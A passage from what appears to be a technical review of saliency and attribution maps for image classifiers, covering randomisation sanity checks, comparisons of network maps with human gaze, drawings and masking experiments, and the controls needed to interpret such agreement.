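Yona and Greenfeld tested only these two methods and judged the maps by eye. The maps may not be accurate in general, since both methods also highlighted the uninformative square in the BlockMNIST test. Yona and Greenfeld also compared trained networks with completely random ones, so their results don't show that guided backpropagation responds to the last layers. The lower layers could have learned to suppress the baboon, and the guided backpropagation maps would reflect that. This fits the corrected sanity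 checks, in which the guided backpropagation maps changed once the lower layers were random.

### Images, text and the input multiplier

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, ran the cascading test on the image classifier Inception and on BERT, a language network they had trained to classify sentences as positive or negative. They used integrated gradients with and without the final multiplication by the difference between the input and the baseline.

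For images, SSIM between the original and randomised maps was almost twice as high with the multiplier as without it. When the researchers trained a network on shuffled MNIST labels, the digit was still visible in maps with the multiplier, while maps without it looked random. For text, the attributions changed after randomisation with or without the multiplier, and the median cosine similarity was close to zero. BERT represents each word as a long list of numbers, and the researchers added up the attributions over the list to get one score per word. Positive and negative values largely cancelled, which removed most traces of the input.

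Kokhlikyan and colleagues conclude that maps are more sensitive to randomisation for text than for images, but part of the difference comes from using SSIM for one and cosine similarity for the other. Their rank correlations fell to about zero for images too, as soon as the last layer was randomised. The effect of the multiplier is better supported because it appears within a single network and measure. Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend comparing maps with and without the multiplier.

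They also found that randomising Inception made its output less smooth, which makes the numerical averaging in integrated gradients less accurate. So part of the change in a map may come from this inaccuracy rather than from a change in the features the network uses.

### Two revised tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to repair the test with two new versions in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Both randomise the network from the bottom layer up, which destroys the simplest features first instead of leaving them intact to affect the map. Two of the researchers had worked on the critique by Binder and colleagues, so the studies are not fully independent.

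*Smooth MPRT* (MPRT is the model parameter randomisation test) reduces noise in the maps by averaging them over 50 noisy copies of a picture, as SmoothGrad does, before comparing the trained and randomised networks. If noise had been making gradient methods look good, averaging should raise their similarity scores. It did, while guided backpropagation's scores hardly changed. But the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Unless a lot of noise survived the averaging, noise explains only a small part of the gap.

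*Efficient MPRT* doesn't compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It measures how complex each one is and calculates the relative increase after full randomisation:

score = (complexity after − complexity before) ÷ complexity before

To measure complexity, the program sorts a map's values into bins and computes the entropy, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of pixels in bin i. Suppose a map has eight pixels. For the trained network, six fall in one bin and the other two fall in separate bins, which gives an entropy of 0.74. For the random network, the pixels are spread evenly over four bins, which gives 1.39. The score is the relative increase, (1.39 − 0.74) ÷ 0.74 ≈ 0.88. The idea is that a random network's answers carry less information, so a faithful map should become more disordered. A program that always returns noise scores about zero, because its maps are equally disordered for both networks.

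Hedström and colleagues applied this test to ten attribution methods, and the ranking changed substantially. Guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad, reversing the original result. No method was best on every combination of network and dataset. In some settings, Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a form of layer-wise relevance propagation ranked slightly below random noise.

The new ranking isn't a more trustworthy measure of faithfulness, because entropy ignores location. If randomisation moved every bright pixel from a bird to the sky without changing the values, the score would be zero even though the map had changed completely. Guided backpropagation may also have ranked higher for a reason unrelated to faithfulness. It tends to reconstruct most of the picture in a random network but only part of it in a trained one, and filling in the rest could raise the entropy.

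The researchers also evaluated the tests themselves, checking whether each gave stable results after minor changes to the pictures or weights and different results after disruptive ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, every version of the tests scored between 0.52 and 0.74. One of the new tests did best in all 16 comparisons, but many of the differences were no larger than the variation between runs. The maps from all the attribution methods changed to some degree after randomisation, so Hedström and colleagues conclude that every method passes if passing only requires a map to be sensitive to the weights.

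### How researchers use the test now

In *Hidden Monotonicity*, Zimmermann and Loho (2026) treat the randomisation test as one check among several, calling it a "complementary diagnostic tool" and citing the critique by Binder and colleagues. They split a trained network into two networks without negative weights. The difference between the two networks' outputs exactly equals the original output. They use the pair to make new kinds of attribution map, which they evaluated mainly by removing pixels, comparing the maps with outlines of the objects, and checking the maps' stability.

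The test exposed a problem with one of their own methods, SplitLRP. After they randomised the last three layers of VGG-16, the SplitLRP maps had a signed rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals and a HOG correlation of about 0.99. SSIM was only 0.45 to 0.56, so anyone using it alone would have concluded that the maps had changed considerably. The features that survive in the lower layers can hardly explain such near-perfect similarity. Zimmermann and Loho attribute it to the way gradients grow in a network without negative weights. The repeated averaging that Sixt and colleagues described is another plausible cause.

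Their results also show, on a smaller scale, the gap that Binder and colleagues found. SplitLRP can produce its map at different layers, and the layer 26 maps changed more after randomisation than those from earlier layers. But when the researchers removed pixels in order of importance, the layer 7 map did far better, scoring 2.291 against 1.473 for layer 26 and 1.585 for a random order (a higher score means the class score fell faster). They had chosen layer 7 for its performance on this kind of test, though on different pictures. Guided backpropagation also beat integrated gradients on pixel removal, by 2.302 to 1.851 on VGG-16 and by 1.757 to 1.226 on ResNet-18.

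Other papers draw stronger conclusions from a pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports low correlations between a vision transformer's maps before and after randomisation, and takes them to suggest that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. The low correlations are evidence that the maps depend on the weights, but they don't show that the maps highlight the right regions. A method can also be designed to pass. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modifies gradient times input so that the outline of the digit disappears when the network is trained on shuffled labels. This removes a known fault, but a method designed to pass the checks needs evidence from some other test.

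Summaries of sanity checks can leave out details that affect the result. In their 2026 survey, Sarpong and Commey rightly separate sanity-check results from mathematical properties, because the results depend on the implementation, network and dataset. But they list integrated gradients as passing both checks without saying whether the maps were signed or included the input multiplier. They also write that a failure means a map does not depend on what the network has learned, which is too strong when the failure could come from the pictures or the surviving features.

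### What a failure or a pass means

A signed map clearly fails the check if it stays nearly identical after someone randomises every layer. Such a map can't be showing what the network had learned. A partial resemblance is ambiguous, but researchers can narrow down the cause by using pictures with several objects, removing the input multiplier, or comparing maps for two classes in the same trained network.

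Passing a sanity check proves less than it seems to. If a method always gives the same map for the same network and picture, any change in the map after the weights are randomised must come from the weights. A method that uses random sampling also needs to be run twice on the same network and picture, to measure how much its maps differ when the weights haven't changed.

Even a map that depends on the network's weights may not show which parts of the picture the network used. For example, a program could use the weights as the starting value for a random-number generator and draw the map from the output. Changing a single weight would change the map completely, so the map would get the best possible score on the test despite containing no such information.

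The amount a map changes when the network's weights are randomised can't rank methods by faithfulness, because we don't know how much a faithful map would change. Any change beyond that amount may be noise. Binder and colleagues accept the original principle that a map should respond to the network's weights, but they recommend using the similarity score only to decide whether randomisation had an effect. The main evidence against using guided backpropagation to explain a label is therefore that it produces similar maps for different classes. Its poor randomisation scores don't establish that the plain gradient is more faithful.

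## Do networks and people rely on the same parts of an image?

Comparisons of networks with people have given very different results. Langlois and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.71 between one network's maps and human maps. Müller and colleagues found that the areas that mattered most to a network in landscape photographs barely overlapped with the areas people selected. The two studies used different attribution methods, human tasks and pictures, and each of these can change the result as much as the choice of network.

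### Six human tasks and one combined map

Langlois and colleagues had six human maps for each of their 25 pictures. Because the maps often disagreed, the researchers also combined them using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of several measures that captures as much of their variation as possible. They gave the three eye-tracking maps less weight so that gaze wouldn't dominate. The combined map correlated at 0.73 to 0.81 with five of the human maps, and at 0.42 with the map from the task in which people placed the dot from memory.

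On the network side, they tested ten ordinary classifiers, from AlexNet, an early and fairly simple convolutional network, to a vision transformer. Some had learned from ImageNet, some from CIFAR-100, a set of photographs only 32 pixels wide, and some from Places365, a collection of scenes. The researchers made six maps for each network, all for the label it ranked first:

- Three used guided backpropagation: the basic method, a version multiplied by the picture, and a version averaged over 30 noisy copies of the picture, as in SmoothGrad.
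- Three were class activation maps: Grad-CAM and two related methods. Instead of using gradients, Score-CAM weights each channel by the class score when the network sees only what that channel highlights. CAMERAS combines results from several image sizes.

Four more networks had trainable attention modules, which learn along with the rest of the network to produce masks that give some regions more weight in later steps. The researchers used these masks directly as maps.

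| Kind of map | Average correlation with the combined human map |
|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 0.51 |
| Trainable attention modules | 0.38 |
| Class activation maps | 0.27 |

The highest correlation, 0.71, came from applying the noise-averaged version of guided backpropagation to an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. The worst combinations of network and method had correlations of about zero. Across all six human measures, the choice of method explained 35.9% of the variance in the scores, the network's architecture 25.3%, and the training set only 1.5%.

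The same AlexNet scored much lower with Grad-CAM and Score-CAM, and ResNets had the highest average across methods, at 0.54. Calling AlexNet the most human-like of these networks would therefore be misleading.

The result for attention modules surprised the researchers, because engineers often design these modules to imitate human attention. A ResNet-101 with a module scored 0.32, while guided backpropagation on an ordinary ResNet-101 scored 0.63. But these scores come from different kinds of map as well as different networks. The module produces a class activation map, and its score is close to the average for such maps from ordinary networks. Another module, which produces its masks at intermediate layers, scored 0.53. The low scores may therefore reflect the type of map more than how the networks process images.

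Class activation maps may also have scored low for reasons unrelated to what the networks use. Langlois and colleagues blurred maps to make rough and smooth ones comparable, but blurring can't add detail to a coarse map. The human tasks also differed from what these maps are meant to explain. Grad-CAM shows the evidence for one label, whereas people looking freely at a street or remembering where a dot was have no reason to concentrate on one object.

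### Why the combined map gives a higher score

The best networks matched the combined map better than they matched any single human map. The highest correlations with the single maps ranged from 0.36 to 0.65. Langlois and colleagues conclude that the networks' maps capture what the six tasks have in common.

Averaging alone could produce an increase of this size. Suppose a network's map has a correlation of 0.5 with each of six human maps, and the human maps have correlations of 0.4 with one another. The network's correlation with their average is then:

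(6 × 0.5) ÷ √(6 + 30 × 0.4) = 3 ÷ 4.24 ≈ 0.71

The researchers considered whether combining the maps had merely reduced noise. They think this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because each human measure was fairly reliable and the differences between tasks were systematic. This answers the worry about noise well, but the tasks could still share something simple, such as the position of the main object or closeness to the centre of the frame. The researchers didn't compare the networks with a plain centre map, which would have helped to rule this out.

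All of these results come from only 25 pictures, because mapping a single picture took more than a hundred people. The error bars show how much the scores would vary with different participants, not with different pictures. When the researchers repeatedly tested the best combination on a random 13 of the 25, its correlation averaged 0.71 with a standard deviation of 0.03. So the result doesn't depend on one or two unusual pictures, but it could differ for another collection.

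### Hiding parts of the pictures

Two maps can highlight the same region even when neither people nor networks need it. Langlois and colleagues therefore ran one masking experiment on people and another on networks.

In the experiment on people, 3,600 participants saw greyscale versions of the pictures for 200 milliseconds and then chose the words that best described each one. A mask made from one of AlexNet's maps hid half of each picture and showed the rest more clearly where the map had higher values. The mask came from either that picture's map or another picture's map. The researchers randomly rotated the masks from other pictures and used only those whose correlation with the picture's own mask was below 0.4.

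They scored the answers with d′, a measure that allows for guessing:

d′ = Z(hit rate) − Z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is how often people chose a description when it was right, and the false-alarm rate is how often they chose it when it was wrong. The function z converts each rate into standard deviations on a normal curve. For example, rates of 84% and 16% give a d′ of about 1 − (−1) = 2. People who chose a description equally often whether it was right or wrong would score 0.

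People did better with the right mask than with the wrong one for all three methods tested (noise-averaged guided backpropagation, Score-CAM and Grad-CAM). The right masks from guided backpropagation helped the most, so the maps that best matched human maps also revealed the parts of the picture most useful to people. But the experiment used AlexNet only to make the masks, so it can't show that AlexNet relied on those parts. Guided backpropagation's performance on sanity checks makes it doubtful that AlexNet did.

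The experiment on networks avoids this problem because it needs no attribution method. The researchers masked colour pictures with the human maps and checked what happened to the label that each network had given the full picture:

score = N ÷ (r + N)

N is the number of categories the network can choose from, and r is the rank of the original label after masking. All the human maps gave higher scores when the mask came from the same picture than when it came from another. This difference tended to be larger for maps from the patch ratings than for fixation maps, so the parts people rated as recognisable seem to have predicted what the networks needed better than the parts people looked at.

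This is the study's best evidence that people and networks rely on the same parts of an image. Centre bias can't easily explain it, because the wrong masks came from human maps of other pictures, and those maps should have a similar bias.

The effect is hard to interpret, though, because a lower average score could mean that many labels dropped a little in rank or that a few dropped a long way. With 1,000 categories, the score is 0.999 if the original label stays first, 0.990 if it drops to tenth place, and 0.5 if it comes last. The researchers report statistically significant effects for only five individual pictures: a lighthouse, a boat, a house, a dog and a beach. The test is also coarse, since a mask that revealed the whole dog would help a network even if the network used the dog's coat and people used its face.

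### Comparing classifiers with gaze

Studies that compare classifiers with human gaze have mostly found a weak match. Ebrahimpour, Falandays and colleagues (2019), in *Do humans look where deep convolutional neural networks "attend"?*, tracked people's eyes as they named as many objects as possible in complex scenes. Van Dyck, Kwitt and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing object recognition in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, used simple pictures with one prominent central object. They showed each picture for around 150 milliseconds, which gave people time for only one fixation. According to a review by Müller and colleagues, both studies found low similarity between people and networks.

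Ebrahimpour and colleagues' task probably contributed to the low similarity. Someone who has to name everything in a kitchen must look all around it, while a classifier needs evidence for only one label. This difference can't explain the result of van Dyck and colleagues, whose participants saw one object and had time for one look. But a single fixation is poor evidence of which parts of an image someone used, since people can recognise an object from parts they aren't looking at directly.

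The match between networks and people also varied within these studies. In Ebrahimpour and colleagues' study, it depended on the attribution method. Van Dyck and colleagues found a closer match for living things than for other objects, perhaps because faces attracted people's gaze. They also found a closer match for networks whose units respond to areas of the image similar in size to those in biological vision.

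Müller and colleagues describe a similar pattern in medicine. Radiologists' gaze matched networks' maps better on abnormal chest X-rays than on normal ones, presumably because an abnormality is a definite target for both. In a study of skin diseases, the match was poor for pictures that showed lips, hair or fingernails, because the network used these body parts instead of the skin's condition.

### How the human task and the picture change the answer

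Müller and colleagues tested the effects of the human task and the type of picture in a single experiment. Twenty-five people sorted 60 photographs into six categories. Lighthouses and windmills depend on a single object, offices and dining rooms depend on several objects together, and deserts and wheat fields have no defining object at all. Everyone went through the photographs three times, with a different task each time:

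1. *Spontaneous gaze*: they pressed a key to choose the category while a tracker recorded their eyes.
2. *Gaze-pointing*: they also looked deliberately at the areas most relevant to their choice.
3. *Drawing*: after choosing, they outlined the most relevant area with the mouse.

The network was a ResNet-152 trained on Places365, and the researchers used Grad-CAM to map its evidence for the correct category, even when it preferred another. They compared the maps in two ways. For the Dice score, they kept only the top 5% of each map and calculated how much of that area the two maps shared. Two such areas placed at random would get a score of 0.05 on average. They also calculated the Pearson correlation between the full maps. In the results of Müller and colleagues below, each cell gives the Dice score first and then the correlation:

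| Human task | Objects | Indoor scenes | Landscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous gaze | 0.40, 0.31 | 0.20, 0.24 | 0.13, 0.30 |
| Gaze-pointing | 0.37, 0.33 | 0.28, 0.26 | 0.13, 0.28 |
| Drawing | 0.53, 0.55 | 0.31, 0.52 | 0.06, 0.55 |

Measured by the Dice score, people and the network agreed fairly well on objects, less on indoor scenes and hardly at all on landscapes. Drawing gave the best match for objects but scored at about chance level for landscapes. Measured by correlation, agreement did not differ significantly between types of picture, and drawing gave the best match for every type.

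The two scores probably differ because the Dice score depends only on the peaks of the maps. In landscapes, the areas outlined by at least one person together covered 60.5% of the picture on average, compared with 14.3% for objects. Some people outlined all the sand in a desert, while others chose a small patch of it. The network's map and the people's map may both give more weight to the sand than the sky, which would raise the correlation, but peak on different patches of sand. Since one patch of sand is much like another, the low Dice score doesn't mean that the network and the people used different information.

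Müller and colleagues also compared the human maps with one another. The average Dice score was 0.45, compared with 0.27 between people and the network. They conclude that people resemble themselves on a different task much more than they resemble the network. The correlations do not fully support this. The network's maps correlated with the drawings at 0.52 to 0.55, depending on the type of picture, while the same people's spontaneous gaze correlated with the drawings at only 0.28 to 0.50. This may be partly because Grad-CAM maps and drawings both cover broad areas, whereas gaze maps consist of small spots. Even so, a poor match with gaze is weak evidence that a network uses different parts of an image, because what people look at can differ from what they consider relevant.

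The researchers compared individual photographs by eye and found more specific differences. Grad-CAM tended to highlight the lower part of a lighthouse or windmill, while people looked at and outlined the upper part, which is more distinctive. Grad-CAM also highlighted a car beside a lighthouse in a town, and missed a lighthouse in snow altogether. People were sometimes distracted too, for example by boats near a lighthouse. When an office contained a person, participants always looked at the person and included them in their drawings, but Grad-CAM highlighted a face only once.

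This experiment used only one network and one attribution method. Everyone also did the tasks in the same order, so people had already seen each photograph twice when they drew their outlines. Familiarity could explain some of the difference between drawing and gaze.

### Attention weights and training without labels

*Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research as showing that the attention of purely visual networks selects different regions from those people select. This is despite the fact that attention weights affect what a network processes next, which may make them seem closer to human attention than attribution maps are. One of the studies it cites, *Understanding more about human and machine attention in deep neural networks* (Lai, Khan and colleagues, 2021), included the task of telling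 similar species of bird apart, which forces people to concentrate on small details.

How a network learns seems to affect whether it relies on the same parts of an image as people. *Emergence of human-like attention and distinct head clusters in self-supervised vision transformers* (Yamamoto, Akahoshi and Kitazawa, 2025) compared the attention of vision transformers with eye-tracking data. Some of the transformers were supervised, learning to classify labelled pictures. Others were self-supervised, learning from unlabelled pictures, for instance by producing similar outputs for different crops of the same photograph. Christian and colleagues report that attention resembled human gaze after self-supervised training but not after supervised training of the same architecture.

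This doesn't conflict with the small effect of training that Langlois and colleagues found. All of their networks had learned to classify labelled pictures, so the study compared sets of training pictures, not ways of learning.

A network's attention may resemble human gaze without marking the regions the network needs. Dallain, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested this with DINO, a self-supervised vision transformer, in *A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps*. They cite earlier findings that DINO's attention aligns with gaze and often falls on faces and other meaningful parts of a scene. It also picks out the odd item in artificial displays, which programs trained to predict gaze fail to do.

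Their method imitates a series of eye movements:

1. Run DINO on the whole picture and record how much attention the class token gives to each of the 196 patches.
2. Find the patch with the highest weight and reveal a square of 3 × 3 or 5 × 5 patches around it.
3. Exclude that area, so that the next step has to choose somewhere else.
4. Repeat until ten squares are visible, classifying the revealed parts after each step.

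The selected regions preserved most of the accuracy that DINO reached with the whole picture, and they were more informative than regions chosen by programs designed to predict human gaze. DINO had an advantage in this comparison because the same network selected the regions and processed them for classification. Still, the result is a reason not to treat gaze as a measure of which regions are useful to a network. If the most useful regions were those that people look at, the gaze predictors should have done at least as well.

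### Captioning networks and the centre of the picture

Christian and colleagues ran their own experiment on networks that write captions. In these networks, an encoder processes the picture and a decoder writes the text one word at a time. For each word, the decoder computes attention weights over 196 regions of the picture. The researchers paired each of two encoders, a convolutional network and a vision transformer, with each of two decoders. The decoders were an LSTM, an older design that carries a running summary from word to word, and a Transformer, which can use attention to access all the earlier words directly. All four networks learned from the same captions.

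The researchers compared the networks' attention with the gaze of 49 people on 200 photographs, each showing at least one person. In the "social" task, 27 participants said what someone in the photograph was paying attention to. In the "describe" task, the other 22 described the whole scene. The human ceiling, the average rank correlation between two participants, was 0.272 for the social task and 0.248 for the describe task.

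The table gives scores as percentages of that ceiling. In the last two columns, the researchers controlled for centre bias in both the scores and the ceiling. The centre map is the average fixation map of the other 199 photographs, and GBVS is an older program that predicts gaze from contrast.

| Map | Social | Describe | Social, centre-corrected | Describe, centre-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
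| Convolutional encoder, LSTM | 89% | 89% | 68% | 54% |
| Vision transformer encoder, LSTM | 81% | 83% | 66% | 63% |
| Convolutional encoder, Transformer | 74% | 60% | 54% | 48% |
| Vision transformer encoder, Transformer | 57% | 47% | 52% | 36% |
| Centre map | 74% | 94% | −2% | −3% |
| GBVS | 76% | 92% | 20% | 21% |
| Outlines of people | 98% | 80% | 92% | 72% |
| Molmo 7B-D | 86% | 94% | 78% | 89% |
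| Qwen3.5 9B | 76% | 66% | 54% | 32% |

Before the correction, networks with LSTM decoders reached 81–89% of the ceiling and those with Transformer decoders 47–74%. The type of decoder explained 43% of the variance in the scores, and the type of encoder 9%. The LSTMs' lead held on five other similarity scores and after the researchers blurred each map by the best amount. The LSTMs led even though the researchers gave the Transformers an advantage by using whichever of a decoder's 32 separate sets of attention weights best matched people.

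Even so, the LSTM networks spread their attention much more evenly than people did. It covered the equivalent of about 195 of the 196 regions, while human gaze covered the equivalent of 18 to 26. A rank correlation doesn't measure this difference because it depends only on the order of the weights. If the weights are nearly equal, the decoder receives something close to a plain average of the whole picture, so the slight differences that matched human gaze may have had little effect on the caption. However, the researchers averaged the weights over all the words in a caption, so attention may have been more concentrated for individual words.

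The LSTM networks' attention also changed less between the two tasks than people's did, while the Transformer networks' attention changed more. Attention maps for the same photograph had correlations across tasks of about 0.75 for the LSTM networks, 0.66 for people and about 0.35 for the Transformer networks.

The high percentages also reflect a low ceiling. The best network's 89% on the social task corresponds to a raw correlation of only 0.24. If viewers differ randomly around a common pattern, a noise-free map of that pattern could correlate with a single viewer at √0.272 ≈ 0.52. With that ceiling, the network would score 47%.

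A plain centre map did better than all four networks on the describe task. Correcting for centre bias lowered every network's score and narrowed the gap between the decoders. With the convolutional encoder, the LSTM's lead on the describe task was no longer statistically significant. All four networks still matched human gaze to some extent, so they used some information specific to each photograph.

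In an earlier study, Langlois and colleagues reported that attribution maps predicted human maps about as well as GBVS and a similar program, and took this as a sign that the attribution maps were good. Matching GBVS may be much weaker evidence of this than it seemed. Christian and colleagues found that GBVS maps had a correlation of 0.93 with the centre map on their photographs, and that GBVS lost most of its score once they corrected for the centre. However, the two studies used different pictures.

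The type of decoder may also matter less than the main comparison suggests. The LSTM and Transformer decoders differed in size and depth, which the researchers acknowledge could explain some of the gap. Molmo 7B-D, a much larger Transformer-based model that can discuss pictures, scored higher than all four networks after the correction. Here too, the researchers used the set of weights that best matched people, out of 784, so a large Transformer can contain a human-like map, but the model as a whole may not attend to pictures as people do.

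A comparison with brain activity gave a different ranking, so a network that matches gaze well is not necessarily the best match for the brain. Christian and colleagues used the attention maps to predict eight people's brain activity, analysing 907 to 1,000 photographs per person. The type of encoder now made a clear difference, with the convolutional network ahead, while the type of decoder made no difference overall. The maps were worst at predicting activity in the parietal cortex, an area that helps determine where people attend, perhaps because the people in the scanner had to keep their eyes on the centre of the picture.

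### Asking a model where it would look

Zhang (2026), in *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models*, tested whether models look in different places when their goal changes, as people do. Two models that process both pictures and text, Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4, listed the points they would examine in 4,887 scenes, either to find an object such as a bottle or to remember the scene. Zhang compared these points with the fixations of people who had the same goals. When the object was present, Qwen's search points had a correlation of 0.73 with the fixations of people searching and 0.15 with those of people memorising the scene. A model could produce this result just by finding the object, so the scenes without it are a better test. In those scenes the correlations were 0.45 and 0.19, which suggests that Qwen's points reflected where the object was likely to be. Gemma's results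 were similar. But the order of the points hardly matched the order in which people searched, and people's gaze was biased towards the centre during search while the models' points were not. Maps made from the models' attention weights matched people less well than the listed points did, even though Zhang had chosen the layers partly for their fit to human fixations on a small set of other pictures. The listed points also may not show which parts of a picture a model relies on, because it could use general knowledge about scenes to say where to look while using other parts of the picture to recognise what is there.

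## Does agreement with people show that a network has learned what people use?

Langlois and colleagues concluded that "the same visual regions are informative to humans and machines". The network maps that best matched the human maps came from guided backpropagation. But guided backpropagation maps barely change when random numbers replace the weights of the layers that determine the label, so a close match with a human map may reveal little about how the network recognises images.

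If a network's maps don't accurately show which image regions it uses, their match with people's maps isn't evidence that the network and people use the same regions, though both may still do so.

A poor match is just as ambiguous. Müller, Thoß and colleagues, in *Interpretability is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2024), give three possible explanations: the network uses unsuitable areas, the attribution method misrepresents which areas it uses, or people are mistaken about which areas matter.

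### What else could make the maps agree

Most photographs contain something that stands out from its surroundings. A map that marks a boat on open water will match a human map whether the network identifies the boat by its hull, identifies it by its colour or fails to identify it. Centre bias may also raise the agreement score.

Edges could have a similar effect, because guided backpropagation tends to keep the detailed parts of a picture and drop the smooth ones, and people who rate how recognisable a patch is will probably give blank sky a low rating. Blurring could add to the resemblance, since enough blur turns a drawing of edges into a map of where the picture has the most detail. Langlois and colleagues shrank every map to 100 by 100 pixels and allowed a blur with a standard deviation of up to 30 pixels.

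The network's architecture could also be enough, since guided backpropagation can reconstruct a picture from random convolutional filters.

Some of the scores in the appendix fit these explanations well. Noise-averaged guided backpropagation scored 0.71 on AlexNet, 0.68 on ResNet-110 and 0.64 on VGG-19. The last two networks were trained on CIFAR-100, which has no category for dogs, boats or lighthouses, all of which appeared among the 25 test pictures. For those pictures the two networks' maps can only explain a wrong answer, yet on average their maps matched people's almost as well as AlexNet's did. ResNet-110 may still have relied on the same features as people, for example by using the dog's head to arrive at "wolf". But a network's maps can apparently match people's without the network recognising the same objects.

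The best network maps also did only about as well as GBVS and BMS (Boolean Map based Saliency), a similar program that Langlois and colleagues tested. BMS looks for regions surrounded by other regions, since these are often objects against a background. Neither program has learned to name anything, so a map can score this well without object recognition.

Two maps with equal scores may still match different parts of the human map, and a partial correlation could test for this. Suppose the network's map and the GBVS map each have a correlation of 0.7 with the human map. If their correlation with each other is 0.8, the network's partial correlation with the human map, after accounting for GBVS, is 0.33. If their correlation with each other is 0.3, the partial correlation is 0.72, and the network's map must contain a lot that GBVS misses. Langlois and colleagues don't report this calculation.

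### Controls for each explanation

Researchers can test each of these explanations with a control, by replacing the network's map with one that has the suspected cause but doesn't depend on anything the network learned, and measuring how well it matches people.

| Control | What we learn if the real map does clearly better | Who used it |
|---|---|---|
| Image-only saliency model | Contrast, edges and objects that stand out don't fully explain the match | Langlois and colleagues; Christian and colleagues |
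| Centre map | A shared preference for the middle doesn't fully explain the match | Das and colleagues; Fel and colleagues; Christian and colleagues |
| Untrained network with the same architecture | Training contributed to the match | Adebayo and colleagues, but without human maps |
| Network trained on shuffled labels | Learning the correct labels contributed to the match | Adebayo and colleagues, but without human maps |
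| Mask taken from another picture | The mask works because it fits this picture, not because of its general shape or position | Langlois and colleagues, in both masking experiments |

All 14 networks in the study by Langlois and colleagues had learned from correctly labelled pictures. The paper and its appendix describe no untrained network, no network trained on shuffled labels and no centre map. The masks from other pictures are a good control for centre bias, but not for edges or for objects that stand out. A GBVS mask made for a picture of a boat would probably reveal the boat, so it too should do better on that picture than a GBVS mask for a picture of a street.

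The untrained network is the most important missing control, because it would connect the human comparison directly to the sanity checks. Suppose the map from a trained AlexNet scored 0.71 against the human map and the map from an untrained one scored 0.60. Most of the match would then require no learning, so we couldn't tell from the high score whether the trained network uses what people use. It still might, because, as Yona and Greenfeld point out, a random network may respond to the same conspicuous object that is useful to a trained one.

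If the untrained network scored only 0.20, training would have contributed to the agreement with people. A network trained on shuffled labels could then help show what kind of learning was responsible. If its maps matched people's as well as those of a network trained on the correct labels, learning to recognise objects would explain little of the match.

### Can occlusion tests rescue the maps?

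Guided backpropagation, which beat the gradient methods in the occlusion test by Binder and colleagues, has a reasonable defence. If the network relies on the regions that the method ranks highest, and people use them too, it may not seem to matter that the map is insensitive to some of the weights.

But a map can do well on this kind of test without containing any information about the network. The best illustration is a study in which Müller and colleagues gave people and a network the same fragments of pictures. They made four versions of each of the 60 photographs from their earlier comparison of Grad-CAM with gaze and drawings. Each version showed only 5% of the picture, with the rest blacked out. The visible part was the area people had looked at most when asked to look at what was relevant, the area they had outlined most often, or the area ranked highest by one of two attribution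 methods, Grad-CAM and XRAI. XRAI divides a picture into regions of similar pixels and ranks them using integrated gradients.

In the stricter of two classification experiments, 24 people saw a label followed by a fragment and decided whether the two matched. Wrong labels always came from the most similar category, so a fragment of a lighthouse might follow the word "windmill". The network was the same ResNet-152 that the attribution maps were meant to explain. It chose from 365 categories, and the researchers counted an answer as correct if the right category was among its top five.

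| Who or what chose the visible area | People's errors: objects, indoor scenes, landscapes | Network's correct answers: objects, indoor scenes, landscapes |
|---|---|---|
| People's gaze | 4.0%, 6.2%, 12.9% | 35%, 0%, 5% |
| People's drawings | 4.2%, 9.0%, 10.4% | 80%, 0%, 15% |
| Grad-CAM | 15.0%, 6.0%, 15.0% | 30%, 0%, 15% |
| XRAI | 7.5%, 16.2%, 19.4% | 50%, 0%, 0% |

People could get half the answers right by guessing, so we can't compare their performance directly with the network's, but we can compare the rows within each column. On objects, the network did much better with the areas people had drawn than with those from its own attribution maps. The people who made the drawings were only classifying photographs, so the drawings can't reflect anything about the network's weights. Müller and colleagues cite a similar result by Liu and colleagues, who found that maps of human gaze reflected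 what mattered to a network better than four attribution methods did.

An occlusion test can show that a region is useful to a network, but not that the attribution method found the region by tracing what the network did. The network may also be able to answer from a region it doesn't normally use. For example, a network that can name a lighthouse from its lantern alone might still rely on the base of the tower when given the whole photograph.

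The same experiment shows how much the form of a mask matters. People did about equally well with gaze and drawings, with overall error rates of 7.7% and 7.8%, while the network's accuracy on objects was 35% with gaze and 80% with drawings. The two kinds of map covered much the same areas, but the gaze maps were scattered blobs and the drawings were connected shapes. Müller and colleagues suspect that the fragmentation of the gaze maps, rather than their content, lowered the network's accuracy. They propose testing this by drawing attribution maps as similar blobs and checking whether accuracy drops.

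The network recognised none of the indoor scenes when only 5% of the picture was visible, but it improved steadily as more was revealed. People did worst with XRAI's areas at 5%, while the network did best with them at about 25% and above. For objects, the network tended to become less accurate when the area chosen by drawings or XRAI exceeded 5% of the picture, perhaps because the extra area was mostly background. There were only 20 photographs of each type, and often fewer for the larger human areas, because people had paid no attention to the rest of the picture.

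### Comparing patterns of success and failure

Researchers can avoid the need for a human importance map by comparing which pictures are easy or hard for people and for networks. If both rely on the same information, they should tend to succeed and fail on the same pictures, and should keep doing so when the pictures contain only that information.

High accuracy on masked pictures does not show that the mask preserved the original task. Suppose people's accuracy on four whole pictures is 95%, 90%, 80% and 70%. With one mask, it falls to 85%, 80%, 75% and 60%. With another, it is 94%, 92%, 97% and 95%. The second mask makes the pictures easier overall, but the rank correlation with accuracy on the whole pictures is −0.6, compared with 1 for the first mask. The first mask seems to preserve what made some pictures easier than others, while the second changes the task.

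MAPS, the method that Muzellec and colleagues developed, uses this idea to decide which attribution maps best describe what people use. They first tested it on pairs of networks, where they could compare the maps directly:

1. They chose a target network, and then a reference network with the most similar pattern of accuracy on whole pictures. For ResNet-50, this was VGG-19.
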